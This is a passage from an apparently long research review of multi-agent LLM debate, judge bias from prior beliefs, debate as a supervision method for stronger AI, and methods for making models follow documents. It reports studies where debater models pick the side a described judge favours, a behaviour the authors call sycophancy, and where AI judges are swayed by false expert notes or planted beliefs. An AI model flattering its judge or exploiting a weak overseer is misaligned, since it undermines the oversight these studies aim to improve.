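The largest group of changes, 37% of all cases, needed no peers. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model working alone sticks to its first answer. However, these questions exaggerate how unstable GPT-4o is, because Hao and colleagues chose ones on which its copies disagreed. The rate also varies between models. On MMLU-Pro, it was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

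Another test supports a milder version of the claim. Seeing an earlier answer made GPT-4o more consistent, but it still changed some of its answers. On 198 GPQA questions, it changed 8.8% of its earlier answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. When it answered the same question several times without seeing an earlier answer, 22.4% of pairs of answers differed.

Of the 3,277 agents that kept their answer when working alone, 29.3% adopted a peer's answer after seeing what the peers had chosen. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity, but some of it may be chance, because an agent that kept its answer in one attempt alone might have changed it in another. Of the 1,923 agents that changed their answer when working alone, 581 kept it when they saw the peers' answers, either by chance or because peers supported it. Overall, agents changed their answer 37.0%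 of the time when working alone, 46.9% when they saw peers' answers, and 50.6% when they saw peers' reasoning.

Peers can correct an agent only if one of them has the right answer. Among agents that were wrong and had not changed their answer on their own, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a majority that was right. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents with similar support from their peers. After seeing peers' answers, wrong agents with at least one right peer switched to the right answer 33% of the time, while right agents switched to a peer's wrong answer 24% of the time. The agents favoured right answers, but reasoning raised both rates by similar amounts, to 40% and 32%.

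The number of peers with the right answer had a much larger effect. When Hao and colleagues planted the answers of four peers, GPT-4o was right 5.6% of the time with no right peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

Reasoning that contains no real argument can also persuade a model. In 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, one peer gave a wrong answer in four ways. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer.

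| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| The answer and general text that solves nothing | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| The answer and a plausible but wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer more often when it came with empty text, but DeepSeek adopted it less often. All three models were most persuaded by a plausible wrong argument. The choice of cases probably explains part of GPT-4o's higher rates, so comparisons between columns are less reliable than comparisons within a column. The arguments were also longer than the other messages, and length alone could have had some effect.

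### Whether debate does better than a vote

Voting can improve accuracy before any debate begins. If five agents answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li argued that voting produced most of the gains researchers had credited to debate. Hao and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that a vote on the agents' initial answers explains much of the improvement.

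The objection has a mathematical basis, which Choi and colleagues restate in their work on names. Suppose that all agents have the same probability $p$ of giving the right answer, and let $W$ be the total identity weight that an agent adds in one round. On average, a share $p$ of that weight goes to the right answer. If $\alpha$ is the agent's belief weight on the right answer and $Z$ is now its total weight before the round, its expected probability of being right afterwards is

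$$\frac{\alpha + W p}{Z + W} = p$$

because $\alpha = pZ$. In the earlier example, if the answer with a weight of 3 out of 5 is the right one, $p$ is 0.6. Each round adds a total weight of 3, of which 1.8 goes to the right answer on average, and 4.8 out of 8 is again 0.6. A particular debate may push an agent towards the truth or away from it, but the two effects cancel on average. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

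Debate could even make the majority vote less accurate, because voting works best when the agents' errors are independent. If all five agents in the example copied one agent's answer, the majority would be right only 60% of the time.

The proof depends on treating every answer as a count. Agents in this model never check arguments, so a good argument has no more effect than a bad one. If real agents can tell good arguments from bad even some of the time, debate can improve on $p$. Hao and colleagues' data show a tendency to favour right answers, which suggests that real agents can do this at least slightly.

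But that tendency did not improve the group's answers. On the questions where GPT-4o's copies had disagreed, individual accuracy was 36.9% at first, 42.2% after each copy reconsidered alone, and 45.9% after a debate with full reasoning. The group's vote was right on 76.2% of all 4,900 questions at first and on 77.35% after either solitary reconsideration or debate. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate corrected 107 of the group's answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens. Individual accuracy can rise without improving the vote when agents in the minority join a majority that was already right.

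Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles seem to provide a strong counterexample, because voting on the initial answers can't explain the gains from debate. On puzzles with four players, voting on the initial answers solved 17%, while voting after debate solved 69%. With eight players, the figures were 3% and 36%.

However, the default team consisted of one strong model and two weaker ones, which could outvote it. The team's initial vote solved only half as many four-player puzzles as the average agent did. Much of the gain may therefore have come from weak agents learning from the strong one. That is a benefit of debate, but it does not necessarily make the team better than the strong model alone. Each agent also revised its solution after every discussion, and Wu and colleagues did not test how much agents would have improved by revising without peers.

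Fact-checking provides a smaller example. When Ning and colleagues removed the second round from MAD-Fact and took a vote after the first, its F1 score for detecting false claims fell from 0.73 to 0.64 on one dataset and from 0.67 to 0.61 on another. F1 combines the share of false claims the system catches with the share of claims it flags that are actually false. Here too, the second round gave agents another attempt as well as a chance to read their peers' views. A version that stopped the debate as soon as the agents agreed performed less well, mainly because a wrong consensus in the first round became final.

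Debate may also work better if each agent reads only some of the others' responses. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, trained a controller called DEAR that measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are, then chooses which peers each agent reads in the next round and how much randomness to allow in that agent's answers. They trained the controller by reinforcement learning, based on whether the group's final answer was right, and left the models unchanged.

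DEAR's developers measure two rates to check that it doesn't simply make agents more stubborn. The harmful conformity rate is how often agents in a minority with the right answer adopt the majority's wrong one. The beneficial correction rate is how often agents in a minority with a wrong answer adopt the majority's right one. Discouraging all changes would lower both. For example, when Hao and colleagues made the agents most likely to follow a peer less likely to do so, harmful changes among those agents fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy.

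The next table compares DEAR with ordinary debate and with a vote on the initial answers. Each figure is the average accuracy, in percent, over four tests.

| Model and type of question | Vote | Ordinary debate | DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 65.2 | 65.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, other subjects | 68.2 | 65.5 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, mathematics | 55.5 | 56.9 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, other subjects | 68.9 | 69.6 | 75.0 |

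Ordinary debate was hardly better than a vote, and in one case worse, although on mathematics with Qwen3-8B it used about seven times as many tokens. DEAR did better than both in every row, so its advantage can't come from voting alone. The comparison isn't entirely even, because DEAR's controller was trained on questions with known answers, while the vote and ordinary debate used no such training. The controller also adjusted how the models generated their answers, so some of the gain may come from that rather than from better choices about which peers to read.

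## Judges whose prior beliefs decide the debate

In another form of debate, two models argue for opposite answers instead of revising their answers and voting. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the transcript and decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. A judge who can't solve a problem may still be able to follow an argument about it. The proposal depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it.

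A judge starts a debate with a prior belief about the answer, and should use Bayes' rule to combine it with the evidence in the transcript. But the judge may count its prior twice, because arguments for what it already believes also seem stronger. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of one answer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and both sides argue equally well. The judge should stay at 80%. If agreement with its prior makes the favoured side's case look four times as strong, the odds become 16 to 1 and the judge ends up 94% sure. When developers use such verdicts as training rewards, they reward debaters for defending what the judge already believes.

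### Scoring agreement as persuasiveness

*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can rate an argument separately from its conclusion. It has the same lead author as *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. Its main dataset, ConvinceQA, contains 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims: 473 matters of opinion, 442 pieces of misinformation and 348 harmful claims. A second dataset, RevealQA, uses 2,947 pairs of sentences that differ only in their subject to reveal preferences that models don't state when asked directly. GPT-4o mini refused to answer when asked which of two religious groups was more moral, but its persuasiveness ratings for the sentence "X are moral" ranged from 2 to 5 depending on the group.

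Zahraei and colleagues had models rate persuasiveness from 1 to 7, and some prompts told the models to judge the rhetoric alone. A bare assertion that matched a model's beliefs could still score 6 or 7 while a well-made argument for the opposite view scored 1 or 2. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. It praised the second statement for relying on evidence, although it contains none. Human raters gave both a 1.

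The average gaps were smaller than those in these examples. Negating a harmful claim raised its score by 0.78 points in Qwen3 4B and 2.56 points in Aya Expanse 8B, and the largest average gap for misinformation was about 3.4 points. But all 15 models showed the bias, and none of the four prompts tested removed it. Telling models to ignore their own opinion widened the gap in 35% to 43% of conditions. An instruction with no effect would widen it about half the time by chance, so this instruction may have helped slightly.

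When models explained their high scores for bare assertions, 88% of the explanations described the argument as lacking evidence but still justified the score, for example by calling the statement a "generally accepted truth". Another 11% appealed to an unspecified scientific consensus, and 1% cited studies that did not appear in the assertion. Since most explanations already identified the lack of evidence, pointing it out to the models would probably not help much.

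A judge could favour true claims because they tend to persuade people, rather than because it already believes them. To rule this out, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, about whom there are no facts. They trained one copy of OLMo 3 7B on 1,002 documents praising Anvik and another on 836 criticising Anvik. Training on praise raised the model's rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" from 1 to 6 and lowered its rating of a strong argument against Anvik from 7 to 1. Training on criticism raised the rating of "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" from 1 to 7.

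Average shifts were between 1.0 and 1.7 points, and some of the original ratings were odd. The model first gave "Soriel Anvik is compassionate", a sentence about an unfamiliar person, the top rating of 7, which fell to 1 after the critical training. But the ratings moved in opposite directions in the two copies, which a general change in how the model used the scale can't explain. Beliefs acquired in training can therefore cause the bias.

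DPO strengthens the bias in judging. In Tulu 3 8B, the gap for misinformation was 2.44 points after supervised fine-tuning, 3.29 after DPO and 3.14 after reinforcement learning. For harmful claims, it was 1.97, 2.44 and 2.38 at the same stages. About four-fifths of each final gap was therefore present before DPO, whereas in the same model's summaries DPO quadrupled the FaithGap. Most of the bias in judging must come from something earlier than DPO, although Zahraei and colleagues' description of DPO as the critical stage of amplification is fair.

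The bias also appears when models judge debates. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models pairs of speeches with identical structure, one for the true side of a claim and one for the false side, and swapped their positions as a control. On harmful claims, the true side scored 2.22 points higher with Gemma 2 9B as judge and 0.36 points higher with OLMo 3 7B. Asking OLMo to explain its reasoning raised its gap to 2.86 points. If the speeches are equally good, favoring the true side is a fault in a judge that has to score them, but not in one that has to find the truth, which should fall back on what it knows.

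### Debaters with beliefs of their own

The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is about debaters who know they are defending a falsehood. Most experiments assign one debater the wrong answer, but a model that believes that answer isn't lying when it defends it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the debaters' beliefs first.

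The researchers collected 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and the most common answer counted as the model's belief. The researchers then paraphrased the questions and dropped any that a model then answered inconsistently, which left 145. They acknowledge that this is a relatively weak test of belief.

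Before a debate, a model chose which side to argue. Its prompt described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's belief, for example a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. Models frequently chose the side that such a judge would favour, but rarely argued against their own belief when the prompt left out the description. Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, though the prompt made persuading the judge the goal. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such character and was instructed to be objective.

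To measure persuasiveness, they used Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the chance that the first wins is

$$P(\text{1 beats 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed, and they also won more often as consultants.

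This result may reflect Haiku's beliefs as much as the debaters'. When both debaters spoke simultaneously, Haiku made 24 judgments on each question, with different debaters and orders, and 84.5% of them favored the same side. Coin flips would produce about 58% agreement. Most models probably share a view on many of the questions, such as whether a student should look up answers during an online exam. On those questions, a debater defending its own belief would probably be defending Haiku's too. Carro and colleagues suspect that Haiku's prior played a substantial role, but they did not measure it. Haiku may also have favored the same side because some positions are easier to defend.

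Ratings of the arguments support this explanation. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that a model had written for and against its own belief, and tended to prefer those against. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they also cited more evidence and engaged more with the opponent. If belief made models argue better, GPT-5-chat should have preferred the arguments for the belief. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, but these could still lose if the judge disagrees with the conclusion.

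Speaking order, as well as prior beliefs, affected Haiku's decisions. When the debaters took turns, it favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models, although speaking last has nothing to do with which side is right.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Researchers can test whether a debate corrects the judge by using questions with checkable answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution and a second copy of it act as critic. The critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker judge, usually from the same model family, then decided whether the solution was correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples. Their updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics.

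Their measure, macro-F1, averages one F1 score for correct solutions and another for incorrect ones. A judge that approves every solution scores poorly even if most of them are right. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, for example, it has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The table gives macro-F1 under four conditions.

| Judge and task | Solution only | With the proposer's defence | With the critic's opening | Full debate |
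|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
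| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues emphasise how far debate improves on consultancy, the second condition. The first column is a stricter comparison because it shows how the judge does with the solution alone, without any arguments. For gpt-oss-20B in mathematics, debate beat consultancy by 0.064 but did no better than the solution alone, so it only undid the harm from a one-sided defence. Debate clearly beat the solution alone in four of the eight rows, and rebuttals added little in those four because the critic's opening was enough.

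A good critic could correct a judge's tendency to approve or reject too readily. Qwen3.5-35B approved wrong programs too readily, and the critic's opening reduced these approvals by 35 percentage points. Opus 4.5 rejected correct solutions to the logic puzzles too readily, and the critic's opening raised the share it accepted by 33 percentage points.

Elasky and colleagues argue that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' correct verdicts for signs of checking. On code, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% of these verdicts when it saw only the solution, but in 16% after the critic's opening and 31% after a full debate. For Qwen3-4B, the rate was 61% with only the solution, 25% after the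 opening and 53% after a full debate. The judges that benefited from debate checked in at least 91% of cases with a critic present.

A judge can discuss a criticism without checking it. In one programming problem, the program should have printed 1 for an input of zero but printed 4, and the critic pointed to that input. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, claimed that the program handled zero as a special case, which it did not, and approved the program with 99% confidence. Judges that check can also invent errors. Qwen3.5-35B rejected a correct program that both debaters had approved, for a bug that one line explicitly prevents.

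It is hard to say which condition matters more, because both failed in the same two pairings in the original experiments, and a judge gains little from checking a critic that knows no more than it does. The later results also cast doubt on how much the better judges checked. Qwen3.5-35B correctly identified 87.5% of the cases where the critic was right and 46.6% of those where the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues write that the judges are probably accepting what the critic says without checking it, though they note that critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, where even a careful judge would do worse.

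Julian Michael, who has also run debate experiments, objected that letting the critic agree makes this an assisted grader rather than an adversarial debate. He also worried that macro-F1 favours debate, because consultancy makes judges approve more. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy, which was higher under debate than under consultancy by about 11 points for both judges in logic and by 7.6 points for Qwen3.5-35B in code. The choice of measure therefore doesn't explain the gains, but Michael's first objection stands, so we can learn little from these results about a debater whose job is to defend a wrong answer.

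The size of the benefit also depends on the judge. Elasky and colleagues replaced the original judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with the 122B model that served as debater. The new judge's macro-F1 in code was 0.801 with the solution alone and 0.837 after a debate, so the better judge gained much less than the original. A simpler prompt for the original judge also cut debate's lead over consultancy from 0.140 to 0.073.

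### People and models with mistaken beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people as judges for their strong beliefs. From 650 candidates, they chose 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks, before and after three rounds with either GPT-4o debaters or a GPT-4o consultant. They could ask questions, and the models could cite sources. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

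| Judges | Debate: accuracy before and after (%) | Consultancy: accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The paper's abstract gives gains of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. About half of the 15.2-point difference arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates.

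The two groups started with almost the same accuracy, so a person's general view of the pandemic was a poor guide to their prior on a particular claim. Their confidence in the claim itself was more informative. After a debate, judges who had been wrong but unsure corrected themselves 61.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for those who had been wrong and confident. Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score, the average squared error of their stated probabilities, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25.

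*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judges more directly. The debates were about claims concerning ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%.

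Those percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. The debate group also began below chance, so even random answers after the debate would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. The consultancy group began at 51%, so random answers would not have improved its accuracy. The study supports Rahman and colleagues' conclusion that debate helps people, but not a precise estimate of how much.

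Carro and colleagues gave model judges a true or false belief in their instructions. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. The effect was larger in panels of three Claude judges, measured before they conferred. Their accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% with a true belief and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% with a false one. Hearing both sides moved Claude further towards its starting belief, as would happen if a judge counted its prior twice. Consultancy moved it away from that belief, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and raising it from 11% to 21% when it was false.

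Other models reacted differently. When judges were given a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. Putting a belief in the instructions also partly tells the judge to play a role, so a judge that keeps the belief may just be following instructions. Without a planted belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude's from 85.3% to 78.9% and that of the small Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude's drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

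Rahman and colleagues got a better result from model judges. They gave GPT-4o the demographic traits and COVID-19 beliefs of their participants, and it reached 78.5% accuracy after debates in which the debaters knew these details. People reached 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona reached 69.8%. The higher accuracy with personas is surprising, since many of the personas were sceptical. Unlike Carro and colleagues' debaters, Rahman and colleagues' debaters could cite sources, which gave a judge something besides its prior to rely on.

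Results from people don't automatically apply to models, even for the same arguments. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models judged whether an argument would change someone's mind, and their judgments agreed only slightly with what had persuaded people. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility and overlap with the topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement.

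### When the prior should win

A judge should ignore its prior when rating the quality of an argument, but use it once when deciding which answer is true. How far the transcript should then move the judge depends on how much easier the true side is to defend. If debaters can argue equally well for anything, the transcript is no evidence of which answer is true. If the true side makes the stronger case in 70% of debates, the stronger case counts like advice from a source that is right 70% of the time. It should change the verdict of a judge who was 60% sure of the opposite answer, but not of one who was 85% sure.

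In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time before it read any debate. If its confidence matched that accuracy, it should usually have kept its answer unless the debates were more reliable. Its accuracy fell after it read the debates, which suggests that it gave them too much weight or weighed the wrong parts. The judges with planted false beliefs gave the debates too little weight, since their confidence came only from an instruction.

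The same rule applies to a critic whose claims the judge can't check. Critics and judges from the same model family may also share blind spots, so a critic's agreement with the judge is weaker evidence than the critic's accuracy alone would suggest.

Some of a critic's claims can be checked. If the critic says that a program fails on an input of zero, the judge can work through that input, and then neither its own prior nor the critic's reputation should matter much. But the judge also has to trust what it finds. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to a database confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly to their new location. It had already read a false note from a supposed expert saying that something was wrong, and it failed the work anyway, giving it a score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the note.

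## Detecting and reducing the error

Which errors an automatic check misses depends on what it compares the answer with. The document in the earlier example wrongly dates Google's founding to 2001 instead of 1998. A fact checker compares the answer with outside sources, so it accepts "1998" even though the document gives another year. A faithfulness checker accepts "2001", which is false, because it compares the answer only with the document.

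The possible checks depend on the task. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) notes that a summary can be checked against its source alone, while checking the answer to an open question requires a known correct answer. Detecting clinging also requires the answer the model gives without the document. If the model's answer with the document contradicts the document and matches its answer without it, the model probably answered from memory.

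Older measures of faithfulness count the words that two texts share, or compare vectors that represent their meaning, so they score "founded in 1998" and "founded in 2001" as almost identical. Entailment checkers instead use a language model to classify whether the source supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Malin and colleagues found that language models used as judges commonly agree best with human ratings.

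Refusals can pass a faithfulness check because they make no claims that could contradict the text. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts into Honoré de Balzac's novels and asked four models about them. One version of the prompt told the models to say they didn't know when the answer was not in the text. With GPT-5 mini's context filled to its limit, this instruction raised the model's faithfulness score from 73% to 90% but lowered the share of plainly stated facts it found from 89% to 72%, because it refused to answer questions whose answers were in the text.

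The score measures only the absence of fabrication, so a model that refused every question would get 100%. The same instruction can improve faithfulness with little loss in facts found. Averaged over all text lengths, it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's faithfulness from 86.7% to 91.2% and lowered the share of facts found by less than one percentage point. FaithConflict, the dataset of paired documents for summarising, counts refusals as unfaithful, so its scores are not comparable with these.

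### A small detector that explains its verdicts

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) describes a detector built on Llama 3.1 8B. The detector reads a document and a claim, then writes its reasoning, an explanation for the user and a label, "faithful" or "hallucinated". A claim is faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. Claims that the document contradicts or does not verify are hallucinated.

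Training began with public examples that already had labels. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote reasoning, an explanation and its own label for each one. Si and colleagues then discarded an example if:

- DeepSeek's label was wrong;
- the explanation did not make Llama more confident of the right label;
- the example failed to help Llama with at least half of a varied set of other cases.

Filtering reduced the data from 52,000 examples to 28,000. After fine-tuning, reinforcement learning rewarded the detector for correct labels, the required format, and explanations that led a weaker model, an untrained copy of Llama, to the correct label. This last reward doesn't test whether the explanations describe how the detector reached its verdict.

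Across 12 test sets, FaithLens averaged a macro-F1 of 86.4, compared with 56.3 for Llama before training and 86.1 for GPT-5.2. The lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, and on RAGTruth GPT-5.2 scored higher, 89.2 to 86.8. FaithLens's clear advantage is cost, at $0.10 to check about 1,200 claims compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2.

By design, FaithLens passes text that accurately repeats a false source. Its two labels also don't distinguish a contradiction from a harmless addition, so a high rate of "hallucinated" verdicts doesn't show that a model is clinging to what it learned.

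### Giving the document more weight

A remedy for clinging should make a model accept more correct input. Its cost in gullibility is the number of right answers that the model now gives up when the input is false. Context-aware decoding, introduced by Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) in *Trusting Your Evidence*, shows this cost clearly because it is a single formula. At each step, the system calculates the logits for the next token twice, with and without the document, and combines them:

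$$\text{score}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid q, d) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid q)$$

Here $y$ is a possible next token, $d$ is the document, and $q$ is the question together with the answer so far. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary decoding. The system then converts the scores into probabilities, which is equivalent to computing

$$\tilde{p}(y) \propto \frac{p(y \mid q, d)^{1+\alpha}}{p(y \mid q)^{\alpha}}$$

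and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a question has two possible answers of one token each. The correct answer has a probability of 0.1 without the document and 0.4 with it, so the wrong answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6 but stays ahead. With $\alpha = 1$, the correct answer gets $0.4^2/0.1 = 1.6$ and the wrong one gets $0.6^2/0.9 = 0.4$. After rescaling, the correct answer has a probability of $1.6/(1.6+0.4) = 0.8$ and is now more likely than the wrong one.

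This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is true. If a false document raises the probability of a wrong answer from 0.1 to 0.4, the right answer is still more likely under ordinary decoding, at 0.6. Context-aware decoding raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.8.

The document raised the odds of the first answer from 1 to 9 to 2 to 3, a factor of 6. The method applies that factor again, which raises the odds to 4 to 1. Setting $\alpha = 1$ therefore doubles $w$, the weight on the evidence in the earlier version of Bayes' rule. This corrects a model that gives documents half the weight it should, but makes a model that already weighs them correctly give them too much.

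The results fit this account. Shi and colleagues tested the method on questions paired with doctored passages, counting the substituted answer as correct. The method raised the accuracy of LLaMA 30B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, from 9.6% to 37.7%. With the original, accurate passages, the model's accuracy rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. FLAN-T5 11B, which had been trained to follow instructions, already gave the substituted answer 73.0% of the time, and the method raised this only to 77.1%. Its accuracy with the original passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

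Jiang, Wu and colleagues tested the two kinds of conflict separately in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026). They asked each model every question in three wordings and kept the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. They then gave the model a correct document for the questions it had got wrong and a false document for those it had got right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with ordinary decoding, context-aware decoding (CAD), and their method, adaptive regime routing (ARR).

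| Model | Correct document: ordinary | CAD | ARR | False document: ordinary | CAD | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5 | 21.8 | 75.0 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 33.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3 | 70.5 | 88.0 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5 | 25.8 | 85.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5 | 66.0 | 84.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 17.0 |

With ordinary decoding, these models already followed nearly every false document, so context-aware decoding could hardly make them do so more often. Surprisingly, it also scored lower than ordinary decoding when the documents were correct. The method also adjusts the probability of ending the answer, so slight tendencies to continue or stop became extreme. Llama 3 named Sudan as the country with the most pyramids and then kept copying the passage, while Qwen shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". The scoring required an exact match, so part of the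 drop came from damaged wording rather than wrong facts.

If the model's top answer is more probable with the document than without it, ARR amplifies the document's effect. Otherwise, it shifts the output back towards what the model would say without the document. The size of the adjustment depends on how much the output distributions with and without the document differ. ARR recovered some right answers when the documents were false, but three of the four models accepted slightly fewer corrections. On Natural Questions, where the questions were ordinary and the documents accurate, Qwen's score fell from 60.4% to 48.4%.

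The rule also favors whichever distribution is more confident, so it can protect a mistaken prior as well as a sound one. In the worked example, the top answer has a probability of 0.9 without the document and 0.6 with it, so ARR would lower the probability of the correct answer from 0.4 to about 0.36.

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) limits the damage by falling back on the model's ordinary answer when the document barely changes the prediction and the model is confident. *From Awareness to Adherence* (2026), a variant for spoken dialogue, limits it by removing only the most informative earlier context from the comparison instead of the whole history. The basic method also roughly doubles the computation, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes, and needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

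*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more selective method. The model first quotes the parts of its prompt that contain user pressure and the parts that contain relevant information. While it answers, the system reduces its attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information. In one test, the user asserted one wrong answer and a passage supported another. The method raised the share of Qwen3.5-9B's answers that followed the passage from 44.0% to 58.2%, and lowered the share that followed the user from 22.5% to 5.5%.

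The passages in these conflicts were deliberately false, and the benchmark counts an answer as correct if it follows the passage. For a question about the world, the model became less likely to accept false claims from users but more likely to accept them from documents. The benchmark also uses only questions that the model originally got right, so it can't show whether ignoring users makes a model reject their valid corrections.

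### Changing the prompt, or starting again

Users can remove the conflict by attributing the text to a speaker. For example, they can say that Anna wrote the sentence about Google and ask which year she gives, instead of presenting the sentence as fact and asking when the company began. "2001" is then the right answer even if Anna is mistaken. Zhou and colleagues proposed prompting for faithfulness in 2023. Shi and colleagues objected that it worked only with large models tuned to follow instructions, but most chatbots now meet that condition.

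Results from Jeripity Venkata and from Zahraei and colleagues show that directly instructing a model to keep to the document can have a large effect, though not on every model. Naming a speaker could have a larger or smaller effect.

Attribution doesn't have to make the model more likely to accept false claims, because it can report Anna's date without treating it as true. But the reader may take 2001 as fact if the reply leaves out Anna's name.

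General advice about when to change an answer seems less useful. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested a system prompt instructing Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason. When challenged, the model abandoned 7.3% of its right answers, compared with 7.9% without the prompt, and corrected 14.2% of its wrong answers, compared with 13.4%. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance.

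Starting a new conversation removes the model's earlier answer and the extra confidence that comes from seeing it. In Ni's experiment with Qwen3.5-27B, this made the model accept far more bare corrections, but also far more bare wrong answers. Anonymizing responses in debates is milder because it keeps the earlier answer but hides whose it is.

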